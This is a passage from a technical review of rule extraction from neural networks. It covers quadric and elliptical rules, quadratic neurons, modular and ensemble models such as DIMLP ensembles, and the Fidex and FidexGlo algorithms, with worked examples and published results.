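and outputs 1 if the result is positive. The sum is still linear in the weights, so the OMLP's training methods carry over, along with their difficulties. Activation patterns and Boolean minimisation also work as before. If one unit tests whether x₁² + x₂² exceeds 1 and another tests whether it exceeds 4, the network can assign the ring between the two circles to the first class, and the rule for the ring has two conditions.

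### The shape of a condition

A quadric condition on d inputs has the general form

q(x) = x′Ax + b′x + c ≤ 0.

Here x is the list of inputs, b contains the coefficients of the linear terms and c is a constant. A is a symmetric d-by-d matrix with the coefficients of the squares on its diagonal and half of each product's coefficient on either side of it. Rotating the axes to line up with the eigenvectors of A, which are d perpendicular directions, makes the products disappear. The coefficient of the square along each direction is then the corresponding eigenvalue, and the signs of the eigenvalues determine the shape:

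| Eigenvalues of A | Boundary | Region where q(x) ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| all positive | ellipsoid | the inside |
| all negative | ellipsoid | the outside |
| some positive, some negative, none zero | hyperboloid | one piece or two |
| one zero, the others positive | paraboloid | the inside of the bowl |
| all zero | plane | one side |

If all the eigenvalues are positive, the region can be empty, as with x₁² + x₂² + 1 ≤ 0. A paraboloid also needs a linear term in the direction with the zero eigenvalue. Without one, the boundary is a cylinder that extends forever in that direction.

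An unconstrained unit will almost never learn a sphere, which needs equal eigenvalues, or a paraboloid, which needs one that is exactly zero. An ellipsoid on ten inputs needs ten eigenvalues of the same sign, and nothing in ordinary training ensures this. A designer who wants a particular shape therefore has to build it into the weights:

- For a sphere, give all squares the same positive weight and leave out the products.
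- For an axis-aligned ellipsoid, leave out the products and keep the weights of the squares positive, for example by training numbers uᵢ and using exp(uᵢ) as the weights.
- For a tilted ellipsoid, compute A as LL′, where L is a triangular matrix with positive numbers on its diagonal.
- For a paraboloid, let one input enter only through its linear term, and give the squares of all the others positive weights.

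The obesity condition, weight − 30 · height² ≥ 0, has the last of these forms. It is easy to read as a threshold on weight that rises with the square of height.

Hyperboloids are harder to interpret because one condition can combine two groups of cases that have little in common. For example, x₂² − x₁² + 1 ≤ 0 holds in two separate regions, x₁ ≥ √(1 + x₂²) and x₁ ≤ −√(1 + x₂²), with a gap at least 2 wide between them. In general, a hyperboloid's region q(x) ≤ 0 has two pieces when exactly one eigenvalue is negative and q is positive at the centre. A plane through the gap separates them. In the example, adding "x₁ > 0" to one copy of the rule and "x₁ < 0" to another gives two rules that each describe one group. Bologna's list of shapes doesn't include hyperboloids, so the HOOMLP may have constrained its units to avoid them.

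### Reading an ellipsoid

Written out as a polynomial, an ellipsoid reveals little about where it lies. If no eigenvalue is zero, its centre m and its half-axes follow from

m = −½A⁻¹b, k = c + ½b′m, half-axis i = √(−k/λᵢ),

where k is the value of q at the centre and λᵢ is the eigenvalue for that axis.

Take the condition 4x₁² + x₂² − 8x₁ + 4x₂ + 4 ≤ 0. It has no products, so the eigenvalues are simply 4 and 1. The centre is (1, −2), k is −4, and the half-axes are 1 and 2. The condition is therefore the same as

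(x₁ − 1)² + (x₂ + 2)²/4 ≤ 1.

The rule describes a tolerance around a typical case. Input x₁ may differ from 1 by up to 1, and x₂ may differ from −2 by up to 2, but the more one deviates, the less the other may. If x₁ = 1.8, for example, x₂ may differ from −2 by at most 1.2. A specialist who knows the typical values can check such a rule directly.

The condition 5x₁² − 6x₁x₂ + 5x₂² ≤ 8 looks no more complicated, but its product term tilts the ellipse. The eigenvalues are 2, in the direction where both inputs rise together, and 8, in the direction where one rises as the other falls. The half-axes are therefore 2 and 1, turned by 45 degrees, and the condition becomes

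(x₁ + x₂)²/8 + (x₁ − x₂)²/2 ≤ 1.

The point (1.2, 1.2) lies inside the ellipse and (1.2, −1.2) lies outside, although each input is equally far from its typical value in both cases. Explaining why requires the sum and the difference of the inputs, which are again weighted sums. Separate ranges for x₁ and x₂ approximate the ellipse poorly. The smallest box around the ellipse has 37% of its area outside the ellipse, and the largest box inside covers only 32% of the ellipse. With ten inputs, a tilted ellipsoid can involve ten weighted sums of ten inputs each, which makes it much harder to understand than a single oblique condition.

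### Ellipsoids from radial basis function networks

The radial basis function (RBF) network, an older design, works with distances from typical cases. Each hidden unit has a centre cᵢ and outputs exp(−βᵢ‖x − cᵢ‖²), which is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 with distance. The network takes a weighted sum of these outputs. For a single unit, the condition "output above 0.5" describes a sphere with a squared radius of 0.693/βᵢ, or an axis-aligned ellipsoid if each input has its own width.

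Some extraction methods turn these round regions into boxes. In *Knowledge Extraction from Radial Basis Function Networks and Multi-layer Perceptrons*, McGarry, Wermter and MacIntyre use a procedure similar to the earlier RULEX. It converts each hidden unit into one rule with a lower and an upper bound on each input, computed from the unit's centre, its width and a steepness value that they found by trial. The conversion is fast, and the user knows from the number of units how many rules to expect. The procedure gave fewer rules than a method for MLPs on the iris data, but more on a noisy version of XOR.

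Boxing a sphere adds corners where the unit hardly responds. Suppose that a unit's output is 0.5 on the surface of a sphere and that a box just encloses the sphere:

| Inputs | Share of the box inside the sphere | Unit's output at a corner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 31% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 0.001 |

With ten inputs, almost all of the rule's box lies outside the sphere that the unit accepts. A smaller box avoids this but misses much of the sphere.

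Converting units one by one also ignores their combined effect. If the network chooses a class when two units' outputs add up to more than 0.5, a case that gets 0.4 from each belongs to the class but lies outside both spheres. The conversion can therefore miss cases where units overlap, although McGarry and colleagues state that it is certain to cover the network's entire input space.

Bondarenko and Borisov (2012), in *The Extraction of Elliptical Rules*, also use round shapes, but apply them to the whole network instead of single units. Their program searches for the largest axis-parallel ellipsoid that fits inside the region the network assigns to a class. It then looks for another that adds as much new volume as possible, with a penalty on centres that lie deep inside earlier ellipsoids. The search ends when the ellipsoids cover all the training cases in the region or reach a maximum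 number.

They tested the program on an artificial dataset with two inputs:

| Hidden units | Mean number of ellipsoids | Network accuracy (%) | Ellipsoid accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 91.1 | 88.7 |
| 6 | 4.4 | 90.5 | 90.3 |
| 7 | 5.1 | 90.5 | 90.3 |
| 9 | 6.8 | 90.5 | 90.4 |

The ellipsoids lose almost no accuracy for the larger networks. But these networks were no more accurate than the smallest one, so their extra units only led to more rules.

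To check that an ellipsoid fits, the program tests a set of points on its surface. This can miss a gap between the points, or a hole inside the ellipsoid that the network assigns to another class. The number of points also grows quickly with the number of inputs. A grid with ten steps per dimension of the surface has ten points for an ellipse and a billion for an ellipsoid on ten inputs. The search can also get stuck in a local solution. The experiments covered only regions that close within the range of the inputs.

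Bondarenko and Aleksejeva (2018), in *Methodology for Knowledge Extraction from Trained Artificial Neural Networks*, recommend elliptical rules only when there are fewer than four inputs. By their own judgement, they rank oblique and quadric rules, which they treat as one family, first of four families for compactness and last for understandability. Bondarenko (2020) likewise warns that elliptical rules may be a poor choice if the aim is to understand how a classifier decides.

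### Ellipsoids from support vectors

A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The boundary can be curved, and it depends only on the support vectors, which are mostly the training cases closest to it. Núñez, Angulo and Català (2002), in *Rule extraction from support vector machines*, use these cases to decide how far an ellipsoid should extend. A longer account, Núñez, Angulo and Català's *Rule Extraction Based on Support and Prototype Vectors*, gives the procedure in detail:

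1. Start with the mean of the class, called the prototype, as the centre.
2. Draw the first axis from the centre to the farthest support vector. Use a support vector on the opposite side, if there is one, to set the other end, and move the centre to the midpoint.
3. Add the other axes one at a time, each at right angles to the earlier ones, using the farthest support vector that lies roughly in one of the remaining directions. If no suitable case remains, use the largest radius found so far.
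4. Check whether the ellipsoid reaches into another class. It does if it contains a support vector of that class, or if the machine assigns its centre or the end of an axis to that class.
5. If it does, divide the cases into clusters and build an ellipsoid for each. Repeat until every ellipsoid passes the check or the program reaches its limit.

Step 4 checks only a few points, so an ellipsoid can pass and still overlap another class elsewhere. To produce boxes, the program keeps each ellipsoid's axes parallel to the input axes and encloses the ellipsoid in a box.

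In the 2002 tests, on 12 artificial datasets with two inputs, the support vector machines made 78 errors in 1,200 test cases, the ellipsoids 89 and the boxes 94. The ellipsoids needed 31 conditions in total and the boxes 41. The ellipsoids thus had a small advantage over the boxes on problems where most of the true boundaries were curved.

The later tests on ten public datasets show a larger difference, but in coverage. The table gives the three datasets with continuous inputs and the three on which the ellipsoids covered the fewest cases:

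| Dataset | Inputs | Fidelity, ellipsoids / boxes (%) | Coverage, ellipsoids / boxes (%) | Rules, ellipsoids / boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 continuous | 98.7 / 97.6 | 82.3 / 80.7 | 6.1 / 3.8 |
| Wine | 13 continuous | 98.4 / 97.9 | 78.3 / 81.0 | 5.9 / 8.9 |
| Thyroid | 5 continuous | 97.1 / 95.3 | 80.2 / 73.0 | 7.3 / 10.8 |
| Mushroom | 22 categorical | 96.1 / 99.1 | 28.9 / 98.2 | 25.5 / 30.8 |
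| Monk 3 | 6 categorical | 97.5 / 99.1 | 27.6 / 100.0 | 7.0 / 10.0 |
| SPECT | 23 binary | 96.3 / 97.3 | 21.5 / 45.0 | 14.0 / 28.0 |

Over all ten datasets, the ellipsoids covered 53% of the cases on average and the boxes 80%, while fidelity was about 98% for both. Fidelity can stay this high because a case that no rule covers gets the class of the nearest rule. On the SPECT heart-scan data, almost four fifths of the cases got their class this way, so the 96% fidelity is a poor measure of how well the ellipsoids explain the network.

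Coverage was probably low on binary and categorical data because cases with only yes-or-no inputs lie at the corners of a cube, which a box can reach more easily than an ellipsoid. On the continuous datasets, the two shapes covered similar shares of the cases. The number and quality of the rules also varied from run to run because the clustering in step 5 started from random positions. Núñez and colleagues fixed this by using support vectors to choose the starting positions, with similar results on average.

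The printed iris rules show how hard it is to check an expanded quadric. The five ellipsoid rules contain 80 numbers in total, while the six box rules contain 48. The ellipsoid rule for *Iris setosa* includes the term +43.6X₁, where X₁ is sepal length. One setosa in the dataset has a sepal of 5.0 by 3.4 centimetres and a petal of 1.5 by 0.2 centimetres. For this flower, the left side of the rule comes to about 436, although it should be at most 2.64. With −43.6X₁ it comes to 0.25, so the plus sign is almost certainly a misprint. A sign error in a box rule, such as a sepal length between −4.4 and 5.8, would be obvious.

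With the sign corrected, the rule is easier to understand as a centre and a tolerance. The centre is a flower with a sepal of 5.0 by 3.4 centimetres and a petal of 1.45 by 0.25. If only one measurement differs from the centre, the tolerance is about 0.6 for sepal length, 1.0 for sepal width, 0.5 for petal length and 0.4 for petal width. The largest product term, −3.63X₁X₂, links sepal length and width, so longer setosa sepals are expected to be wider too. A sepal 0.6 longer and 0.6 wider than the centre still satisfies the rule, but one 0.6 longer and 0.6 narrower does not.

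### Quadratic neurons

Another line of research replaces the weighted sum in ordinary neurons with a quadratic expression. *Efficient Vectorized Backpropagation Algorithms for Training Feedforward Networks Composed of Quadratic Neurons* (2023) uses neurons that compute g(x′Qx + w′x + b), where g is an activation function. A single quadratic neuron can solve the XOR problem, which a single ordinary neuron cannot. For example, the condition (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5) < 0 holds when exactly one input exceeds 0.5. The paper attributes the limited popularity of quadratic neurons to their many parameters, the amount of computation they require, and a lack of suitable hardware and training algorithms.

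The idea dates back to at least 1998, the year of Bologna's thesis, when *The Extended Piecewise Quadratic Neural-Network* presented a network with spherical, elliptical, hyperbolic and linear boundaries and reported results on one synthetic problem. *On Expressivity and Trainability of Quadratic Networks* (2021) proves that quadratic networks are more expressive than conventional ones, but notes that their training is more likely to collapse and proposes a strategy called ReLinear to stabilise it. *One Neuron Saved Is One Neuron Earned* (2023) argues that the good results of quadratic networks come from their neurons' ability to represent interactions between inputs, not merely from having more parameters.

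This work aims at accuracy and efficiency, but some of it is useful for rules. A single quadratic neuron with a sigmoid output has an exact quadric boundary. Several smooth hidden neurons generally don't, for the same reason that an ordinary MLP's boundary is not flat. Quadratic neurons with ReLU outputs avoid this problem if the layer above them computes an ordinary weighted sum. For a fixed on/off pattern, the network is then a sum of quadratic expressions, which is itself quadratic. Take a network that chooses the first class when

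f = relu(4 − x₁² − x₂²) − relu(x₁² − x₂) − 1

is positive. Where both units are on, f = 3 − 2x₁² − x₂² + x₂, so the exact condition for the first class is 2x₁² + x₂² − x₂ < 3. This is an ellipse, although the units themselves switch on a circle and a parabola. A second layer of quadratic neurons would square such expressions and produce terms of the fourth degree, so the rules would no longer be quadric.

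### Nonlinear conditions in logic programs

A general quadric combines all its terms in one condition. *Learning explanatory logical rules in non-linear domains* (Bueff and Belle, 2024) instead presents a system whose rules can test squares and products separately. The system uses neural network training to do inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit the positive examples and reject the negative ones.

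Each rule combines conditions such as "the square of x is below u", where training adjusts the bound u. To keep the gradient useful, the system replaces the sharp threshold with a sigmoid made 20 times steeper, which outputs 0.88 for a value that satisfies the bound by 0.1. Every condition also has a membership weight m between 0 and 1. A condition with the value v contributes 1 − m(1 − v) to the rule, and the system multiplies these contributions. A condition counts fully when m = 1 and doesn't affect the product when m = 0. After training, the rule consists of the conditions with high membership weights.

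Bueff and Belle aim to recover a formula from data. They divide the continuous output into ranges and treat each range as a class. Their system first chooses a transformation for each input separately, such as a square, an exponential or a sine. It then learns whether to add, subtract or multiply the transformed inputs. Bueff and Belle describe the work as a proof of concept and leave a comprehensive comparison with other neuro-symbolic methods for later.

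Their introductory example uses the formula E = m × c², with both inputs between 0 and 1. The rule for E up to 0.307 is

if m < 0.6 and c² < 0.5 and m × c² < 0.3, then the lowest class.

Each condition is short, but despite the square and the product, the rule is equivalent to a box. The first two conditions imply the third, because 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and c² < 0.5 is the same as c < 0.71, because c is never negative. The rule therefore misses cases such as m = 0.9 and c² = 0.2, where E is only 0.18. The single condition m × c² ≤ 0.307 would describe the class exactly, though it is cubic in the inputs. The example still shows which transformation and which product to look for, and this matters more for recovering a formula than for classifying cases.

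### Conditions that conflict

Extracting short rules from a HOOMLP requires knowing which activation patterns can occur. For an OMLP, linear programming can determine this. Standard software can also efficiently search the overlap between the insides of ellipsoids, because that overlap is convex (a straight line between any two of its points stays within it). But when a unit outputs the opposite value, the case lies outside the ellipsoid, and the region outside an ellipsoid is not convex.

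Checking whether a set of quadric conditions can all hold together is NP-hard in general. The conditions xᵢ² ≤ 1 and xᵢ² ≥ 1 together force xᵢ to be either 1 or −1. If we also require 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 8x₃ = 0, which can be written as two linear inequalities, the conditions can hold together only if the numbers 3, 5 and 8 split into two groups with equal totals. Here they do, since 3 + 5 = 8. Finding out whether a long list of large numbers can be split this way is the partition problem, which is NP-hard. A method that could quickly check any set of quadric conditions would also solve the partition problem quickly.

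Partial tests can still rule out some impossible patterns. The simplest treats every square and product as a separate variable and uses linear programming to look for a solution. If none exists, the pattern is impossible, but a pattern can also be impossible when the linear program has a solution. For example, no x satisfies both x² ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2, but the linear program has a solution with x = 2 and the separate variable for x² set to 0.

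A stronger test is to search for a combination of the conditions that can never hold. The same two conditions can be written as x² − 1 ≤ 0 and 2 − x ≤ 0, and adding them gives x² − x + 1 ≤ 0. The left side equals (x − 0.5)² + 0.75, which is always positive, so the conditions conflict. In general, each condition may be multiplied by a positive number before they are added, and semidefinite programming, an extension of linear programming, can search for suitable multipliers. Three or more quadric conditions can conflict even when no such multipliers exist. In that case, the extractor can use the patterns in the training data instead, as with an OMLP.

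### Scaling and extrapolation

Squaring makes differences in scale much larger. In the heart disease data, blood pressure ranges from 94 to 200, so its square reaches 40,000, while most other inputs are 0 or 1. Over this range, blood pressure and its square also have a correlation of 0.996 if the values are evenly spread, which makes their separate weights hard to learn. Subtracting the mean before squaring removes this correlation, and dividing by the standard deviation puts the inputs on a common scale.

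The finished rule should then be written in the original units as a centre and half-axes, because an expanded polynomial is sensitive to rounding. For example, "blood pressure within 10 of 147" expands to x² − 294x + 21,509 ≤ 0. Rounding 294 to 290 changes the left side to (x − 145)² + 484, which is always at least 484, so the rule would apply to nobody.

A curved boundary can also behave unexpectedly outside the range of the training data. Suppose a unit learns the condition x² − 180x + 5,600 > 0 for high risk, where x is blood pressure and the training values run from 94 to 200. Within that range, the condition is equivalent to x > 140. But the expression factors as (x − 140)(x − 40), so it is also positive below 40, and the rule would group a patient in shock with patients who have high blood pressure.

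Ellipsoids have the opposite problem, because they close even where the class should continue. A rule for high risk with a tolerance of 35 around a pressure of 165 ends at 200, so it doesn't cover a patient at 230. A paraboloid or a plain threshold works better for inputs whose effect only increases. Where a class has a typical profile, the closed shape can be useful, because a case outside every ellipsoid is a warning that the rules don't apply. McGarry and colleagues similarly point out that the hyperplanes of MLPs extend indefinitely, which causes problems with extrapolation. Núñez and colleagues assign uncovered cases to the nearest rule, which hides the warning unless the program also reports that no rule covered the case.

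## Combining interpretable sub-models

Modular Transparent Boxes (MTB), the last design in Bologna's thesis, give rules at two levels. A component rule describes the output of one sub-model, or module, and a global rule describes the output of the whole combination.

This structure can separate different kinds of evidence. In a clinic, one module might assess blood tests and another the patient's history, and a specialist could check each module's rules before looking at the combined ones. In *Process Identification through Modular Neural Networks and Rule Extraction*, Van der Zwaag, Slump and Spaanenburg also argue for modular networks in general, on the grounds that a single large network may not learn usable knowledge about a process, and that any it does learn is hard to extract. They therefore extract rules module by module.

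Only the two levels of rules come directly from the abstract of Bologna's thesis. The abstract doesn't specify the modules or how to combine them, and it reports no tests of MTB. The worked example and the comparison of combiners below are reconstructions. The closest published model is the ensemble of DIMLPs. Bologna and Hayashi describe each network in the ensemble as a transparent box and combine the networks by majority vote, linear combination or nonlinear combination.

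### Component rules and global rules

Suppose module A gives a score of 0.8 if x₁ exceeds 3 and 0.3 otherwise. Module B gives 0.6 if x₂ exceeds 5 and 0.1 otherwise. The combined model predicts the positive class if the mean of the two scores exceeds 0.5.

| x₁ > 3 | x₂ > 5 | Score of A | Score of B | Mean | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 | positive |
| yes | no | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | negative |
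| no | yes | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | negative |
| no | no | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 | negative |

With the same cut-off of 0.5 for each module, A's component rule is "if x₁ > 3, then positive" and B's is "if x₂ > 5, then positive". The global rules are:

- if x₁ > 3 and x₂ > 5, then positive;
- if x₁ ≤ 3, then negative;
- if x₂ ≤ 5, then negative.

When x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 6, B's rule gives the positive class, but the combination gives the negative one. B's rule describes B perfectly but is the wrong explanation of the final decision. The correct explanation is the global rule "if x₁ ≤ 3, then negative", which doesn't mention B's input.

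High average fidelity can hide this problem. Suppose that of 100 training cases, 40 satisfy both conditions, 20 satisfy only the condition on x₁, 10 satisfy only the condition on x₂, and 30 satisfy neither. B's component rule then agrees with the whole combination on 90 cases and A's on 80. All the errors fall on cases where the modules disagree, which are often the cases a user most wants explained. Component rules are still useful there because they show which module was outweighed.

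### Ways to combine the modules

The same two modules can produce very different global rules, depending on the combiner:

| Combination | Global rule for the positive class |
|---|---|
| Majority vote (with two modules, both must be positive) | x₁ > 3 and x₂ > 5 |
| Mean above 0.5 | x₁ > 3 and x₂ > 5 |
| Mean above 0.4 | x₁ > 3 or x₂ > 5 |
| Weights of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, sum above 0.5 | x₁ > 3 |
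| Nonlinear combiner: exactly one module positive | x₁ > 3 and x₂ ≤ 5, or x₁ ≤ 3 and x₂ > 5 |
| Gate: use A if x₃ > 0, otherwise B | x₃ > 0 and x₁ > 3, or x₃ ≤ 0 and x₂ > 5 |

A vote uses each module's class and ignores its score. With three modules that score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the mean is about 0.57 and the class is positive, but a majority vote gives the negative class. The advantage of a vote is that global rules can be built directly by joining the component rules of any majority. This is practical for three modules, which have three possible pairs, but 25 modules have 5,200,300 possible majorities of 13, too many to write out.

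In a weighted sum, small changes to the weights can leave the rules unchanged or alter them abruptly. Let A have weight w and B have weight 1 − w. If only A's condition holds, the sum is 0.1 + 0.7w, which exceeds 0.5 when w is above 4/7. If only B's condition holds, the sum is 0.6 − 0.3w, which exceeds 0.5 when w is below 1/3. The global rule for the positive class is therefore "x₂ > 5" for w below 1/3, "x₁ > 3 and x₂ > 5" for w from 1/3 to 4/7, and "x₁ > 3" for w above 4/7. In the first and last ranges, one module no longer affects the class, although it still contributes to the score.

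A weighted mean with positive weights at least preserves the class when all modules agree. If every module's score is above 0.5, so is the mean. A nonlinear combiner, such as an extra hidden layer, may change the class even then. In the table's example, both modules classify a case with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 6 as positive, but the combined model classifies it as negative. Such a combiner can correct errors that the modules share, but the modules' rules may then explain little about the final class.

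When a gate picks one module for each case, that module's rule and the gate's condition together explain the whole model's decision. The number of rules also stays low. Three modules with four regions each, and one gate condition per module, give at most 12 global rules. The gate has to be interpretable too, since otherwise a rule such as "if x₁ > 3, then positive" holds only for a group of cases that nobody can describe.

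Many gates are soft and blend the modules instead of choosing one. If A's weight is σ(x₃) and B's is 1 − σ(x₃), a case that satisfies only A's condition is positive when σ(x₃) > 4/7, or x₃ > 0.29. A case that satisfies only B's condition is positive when x₃ < −0.69, and a case that satisfies both is always positive. Replacing this soft gate with a hard one at x₃ = 0 simplifies the rules but changes some decisions. For x₁ = 4, x₂ = 4 and x₃ = 0.1, the soft gate gives a score of about 0.47, which is classified as negative, while the hard gate selects A, which gives the positive class.

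The modules can use conditions of different shapes. One module could test whether blood pressure exceeds 140 and another whether weight − 30 · height² ≥ 0, the quadric condition for obesity. If both modules must be positive, the global rule contains one axis-parallel and one quadric condition. This lets a designer use a complex shape only for the inputs that need it.

### Two ways to extract global rules

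The first extraction method intersects the regions of the components. An IMLP module gives the same score everywhere in a box, so the combined score is constant in each cell where one box from every module overlaps. The extractor lists the cells in a table, computes the class of each and simplifies the table. Three modules with four regions each produce up to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells.

The actual number of combinations can be much smaller if the modules share inputs. If all three modules test the same input, each with three thresholds, the nine thresholds divide that input into at most ten intervals, so at least 54 of the 64 combinations are impossible. If the modules use different inputs, all 64 can occur.

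With a weighted mean, the extractor can often stop before it has crossed every module. When x₁ ≤ 3 in the example, A's score is 0.3 and B's is at most 0.6, so the mean can't exceed 0.45. The class is then negative whatever B's score is, and the extractor can write the short rule "if x₁ ≤ 3, then negative". It should cross modules with large weights first, because they settle the class soonest.

Intersecting the modules' regions is harder if the score varies within a region, as it does in a ReLU network. The combined score must then be compared with 0.5 inside each cell, which can create a boundary that no module contains. The number of cells also becomes unmanageable for large ensembles, since 25 networks with ten regions each can produce up to 10²⁵ cells.

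The second method treats the combination as one network. In the example, let h₁ be 1 if x₁ > 3 and h₂ be 1 if x₂ > 5, with both 0 otherwise. A's score is 0.3 + 0.5h₁ and B's is 0.1 + 0.5h₂, so their mean is

0.2 + 0.25h₁ + 0.25h₂.

This is an IMLP with two first-layer units, and the mean exceeds 0.5 only if both units output 1. The extractor no longer needs the component rules.

The same construction works for DIMLPs of any size. Bologna and Hayashi place the networks side by side, set all the weights between different networks to zero, and add a layer that combines the outputs. The result is a single DIMLP with one more layer, so the extraction algorithm for single networks works on it unchanged and still guarantees 100% fidelity on the training set. However, the number of possible cuts grows. For the heart disease data with 13 inputs, 25 networks, each with one 50-step staircase unit per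 input, give 25 × 13 × 50 = 16,250 possible cuts.

Pedagogical methods are an alternative. *A Rule Extraction Technique Applied to Ensembles of Neural Networks, Random Forests* (Bologna, 2021) describes one called REFNE, which generates additional cases with the ensemble, extracts rules from them and allows at most three conditions per rule. Such methods work with any kind of module but must infer each boundary's position from examples, whereas the weights of a DIMLP ensemble give the possible positions exactly.

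### Results for DIMLP ensembles

The networks in an ensemble must differ, or combining them would achieve nothing. Bologna and Hayashi use two methods to make them differ. Bagging trains each network on a random sample of the training cases, drawn with replacement, so some cases appear several times and roughly a third are missing. Arcing trains the networks one after another and makes the cases that the latest network failed to learn more likely to appear in the next sample. By default, an ensemble has 25 networks with equal weights.

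*A model for single and multiple knowledge based networks* (Bologna, 2003) describes an early medical application, in which ensembles of DIMLPs classified electrophoresis gels for non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Proteins appear as spots on these gels. The ensembles were 96.1% (± 1.4) accurate, against 82.7% (± 4.0) for CN2, a program that learns rules directly from data. The extracted rules revealed five spots that were important for telling apart two of the classes, a lymphocytic leukaemia and centrocytic lymphoma.

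Part of the 13-point gap on lymphoma may come from using a network instead of CN2, rather than from combining networks. In the same study, single DIMLPs were significantly more accurate than CN2 on eight of 17 medical datasets and less accurate on one, in ten-fold cross-validation.

The 2018 comparison by Bologna and Hayashi is much broader, covering 25 two-class datasets and 17 model settings. Each combination is run with ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation, for a total of 42,500 training runs. The settings include DIMLP ensembles trained by bagging and by arcing, support vector machines with three kernels, and 200 decision trees with one to four splits each, trained by three boosting methods.

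To extract rules from the trees, Bologna and Hayashi first turn them into DIMLPs. Every path from the root of a tree to a leaf becomes a tiny network that represents one rule. A tree with four splits has five leaves, so 200 trees become up to 1,000 networks. The coefficients from boosting become weights in the layer that combines the networks. The support vector machines become DIMLPs whose first layer rounds the inputs to a fixed grid.

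The table gives the accuracy of the extracted rules in per cent, followed by the average number of rules, for three of the datasets:

| Model | Heart disease | Coronary heart disease | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks, bagging | 84.3 / 20.6 | 91.6 / 44.8 | 73.6 / 56.7 |
| Networks, arcing | 80.5 / 39.3 | 92.3 / 71.6 | 72.6 / 93.9 |
| Trees with one split, modest boosting | 83.1 / 14.5 | 80.5 / 18.9 | 72.3 / 6.0 |
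| Trees with four splits, gentle boosting | 76.5 / 41.7 | 89.1 / 91.4 | 73.1 / 174.2 |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | 81.8 / 19.5 | 86.5 / 34.7 | 73.0 / 170.6 |

No model is best on every dataset. On the coronary data, the network ensembles are clearly more accurate than the simplest trees, so the extra rules seem worthwhile. On German credit, always predicting the larger class would give 70.0% accuracy. Six rules from the simplest trees improve on this by 2.3 points, and 174 rules from the more complex trees improve on it by only 3.1.

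Boosted trees gave the most accurate rules on 14 of the 25 datasets, network ensembles on eight and support vector machines on three. The comparison favours the trees, because they had 12 settings and so 12 chances to come first, while the network ensembles had two. Bologna and Hayashi used default settings throughout and didn't aim to find the best model.

An ensemble's size is a poor guide to the size of its global rule set. On the Australian credit data, 200 trees with one split each reduced to two rules with one condition each. These two rules were 85.6% accurate, against 86.5% for the more than 20 rules from the bagged networks. The rules only had to describe the final class, and most of the 200 trees had no influence on it.

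Bagging tended to produce simpler rules than a single DIMLP, with fewer total conditions on 22 of the 25 datasets. This is probably because averaging removes accidental boundaries that appear in only a few networks. Arcing produced more conditions than a single DIMLP on 20 datasets, probably because its later networks concentrate on unusual cases and add boundaries for them. The best ensemble rules were at least as accurate as the single-network rules on 22 datasets, but the single networks were at some disadvantage because they trained on 80% of the cases, with another 10% set aside for deciding when to stop training.

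Smaller rule sets generally had higher fidelity because they described simpler models. On German credit, the six rules agreed with their ensemble on 100% of the test cases, and the 174 rules agreed with theirs on 88.0%.

Rules are usually slightly less accurate than the model they come from. The median gap between the best model and the best rules is 0.8 percentage points, but it exceeds five points on the Labor, Musk, Promoters and Sonar datasets. All four have fewer than 500 cases, and three have at least 58 inputs. Predictions are more reliable when the rules and the model agree. For the bagged networks on heart disease, rule-based answers are 84.3% accurate overall and 86.8% accurate when the rules agree with the ensemble, but keeping only the answers on which they agree leaves about 5% of cases without an explained answer.

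Bologna and Hayashi also compared their results with published ones for G-REX and Trepan, which produce decision trees that imitate ensembles of 20 networks. The rules from bagged DIMLPs had higher fidelity on every dataset. The comparison is only indirect because the ensembles were different and the earlier results came from a single round of cross-validation.

### Fidex and FidexGlo

The older, tree-based extraction algorithm is slow when there are many inputs. Bologna, Boutay and colleagues (2024), in *Fidex*, replaced it with an algorithm that explains one case at a time. Fidex works as follows:

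1. Pool the possible cuts of all the networks in the ensemble.
2. Start with an empty rule for the class that the ensemble gives to the case. This rule covers every training case.
3. Try every cut, using the side on which the case lies, and add the one that most increases the rule's fidelity. Fidelity here is the share of covered training cases that the ensemble assigns to the same class.
4. Repeat step 3 until fidelity reaches the required level, by default 100%, or until the limit of ten steps.

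In the example with modules A and B, the empty rule for a positive case has 40% fidelity, because 40 of the 100 training cases are positive. Adding "x₁ > 3" leaves 60 covered cases, of which 40 are positive, so fidelity rises to 67%. Adding "x₂ > 5" instead leaves 50 covered cases, and fidelity rises to 80%. Fidex therefore adds "x₂ > 5" first and then "x₁ > 3", which brings fidelity to 100%.

For the case with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 6, the ensemble predicts the negative class, and the empty rule has a fidelity of 60%. The condition "x₁ ≤ 3" covers 40 cases, all of them negative, so Fidex finds the correct global rule in one step. The condition "x₂ > 5", which B's misleading component rule depends on, would reduce fidelity to 20%.

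The search is greedy, so it can miss a pair of conditions that work well only together. It can also stop before reaching the required fidelity. Fidex considers the inputs in random order, and a user can run it again or change its settings. To save time, Fidex can skip a random share of the inputs or cuts at each step.

FidexGlo produces a rule set for all the training cases. It runs Fidex once for each case, ranks the resulting rules by how many cases they cover, and selects rules from the top until every training case has one. Its running time is proportional to

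ν · ρ · d · Θ · s²,

where ν is the number of networks, ρ the maximum number of steps, d the number of inputs, Θ the number of stairs in each staircase and s the number of training cases. Doubling the inputs now only doubles the work, but doubling the training cases still quadruples it, so large datasets remain expensive.

Bologna and colleagues compared FidexGlo with the older algorithm on bagged ensembles of 25 DIMLPs, using ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation. In each pair of numbers, FidexGlo comes first:

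| Dataset | Fidelity (%) | Rule accuracy (%) | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 99.6 / 98.7 | 97.0 / 96.4 | 15.5 / 12.3 | 2.2 / 2.7 |
| Heart disease | 95.3 / 94.6 | 83.3 / 82.3 | 28.7 / 20.9 | 2.6 / 3.3 |
| Ionosphere | 98.0 / 96.2 | 94.1 / 92.5 | 23.0 / 19.3 | 2.3 / 2.9 |
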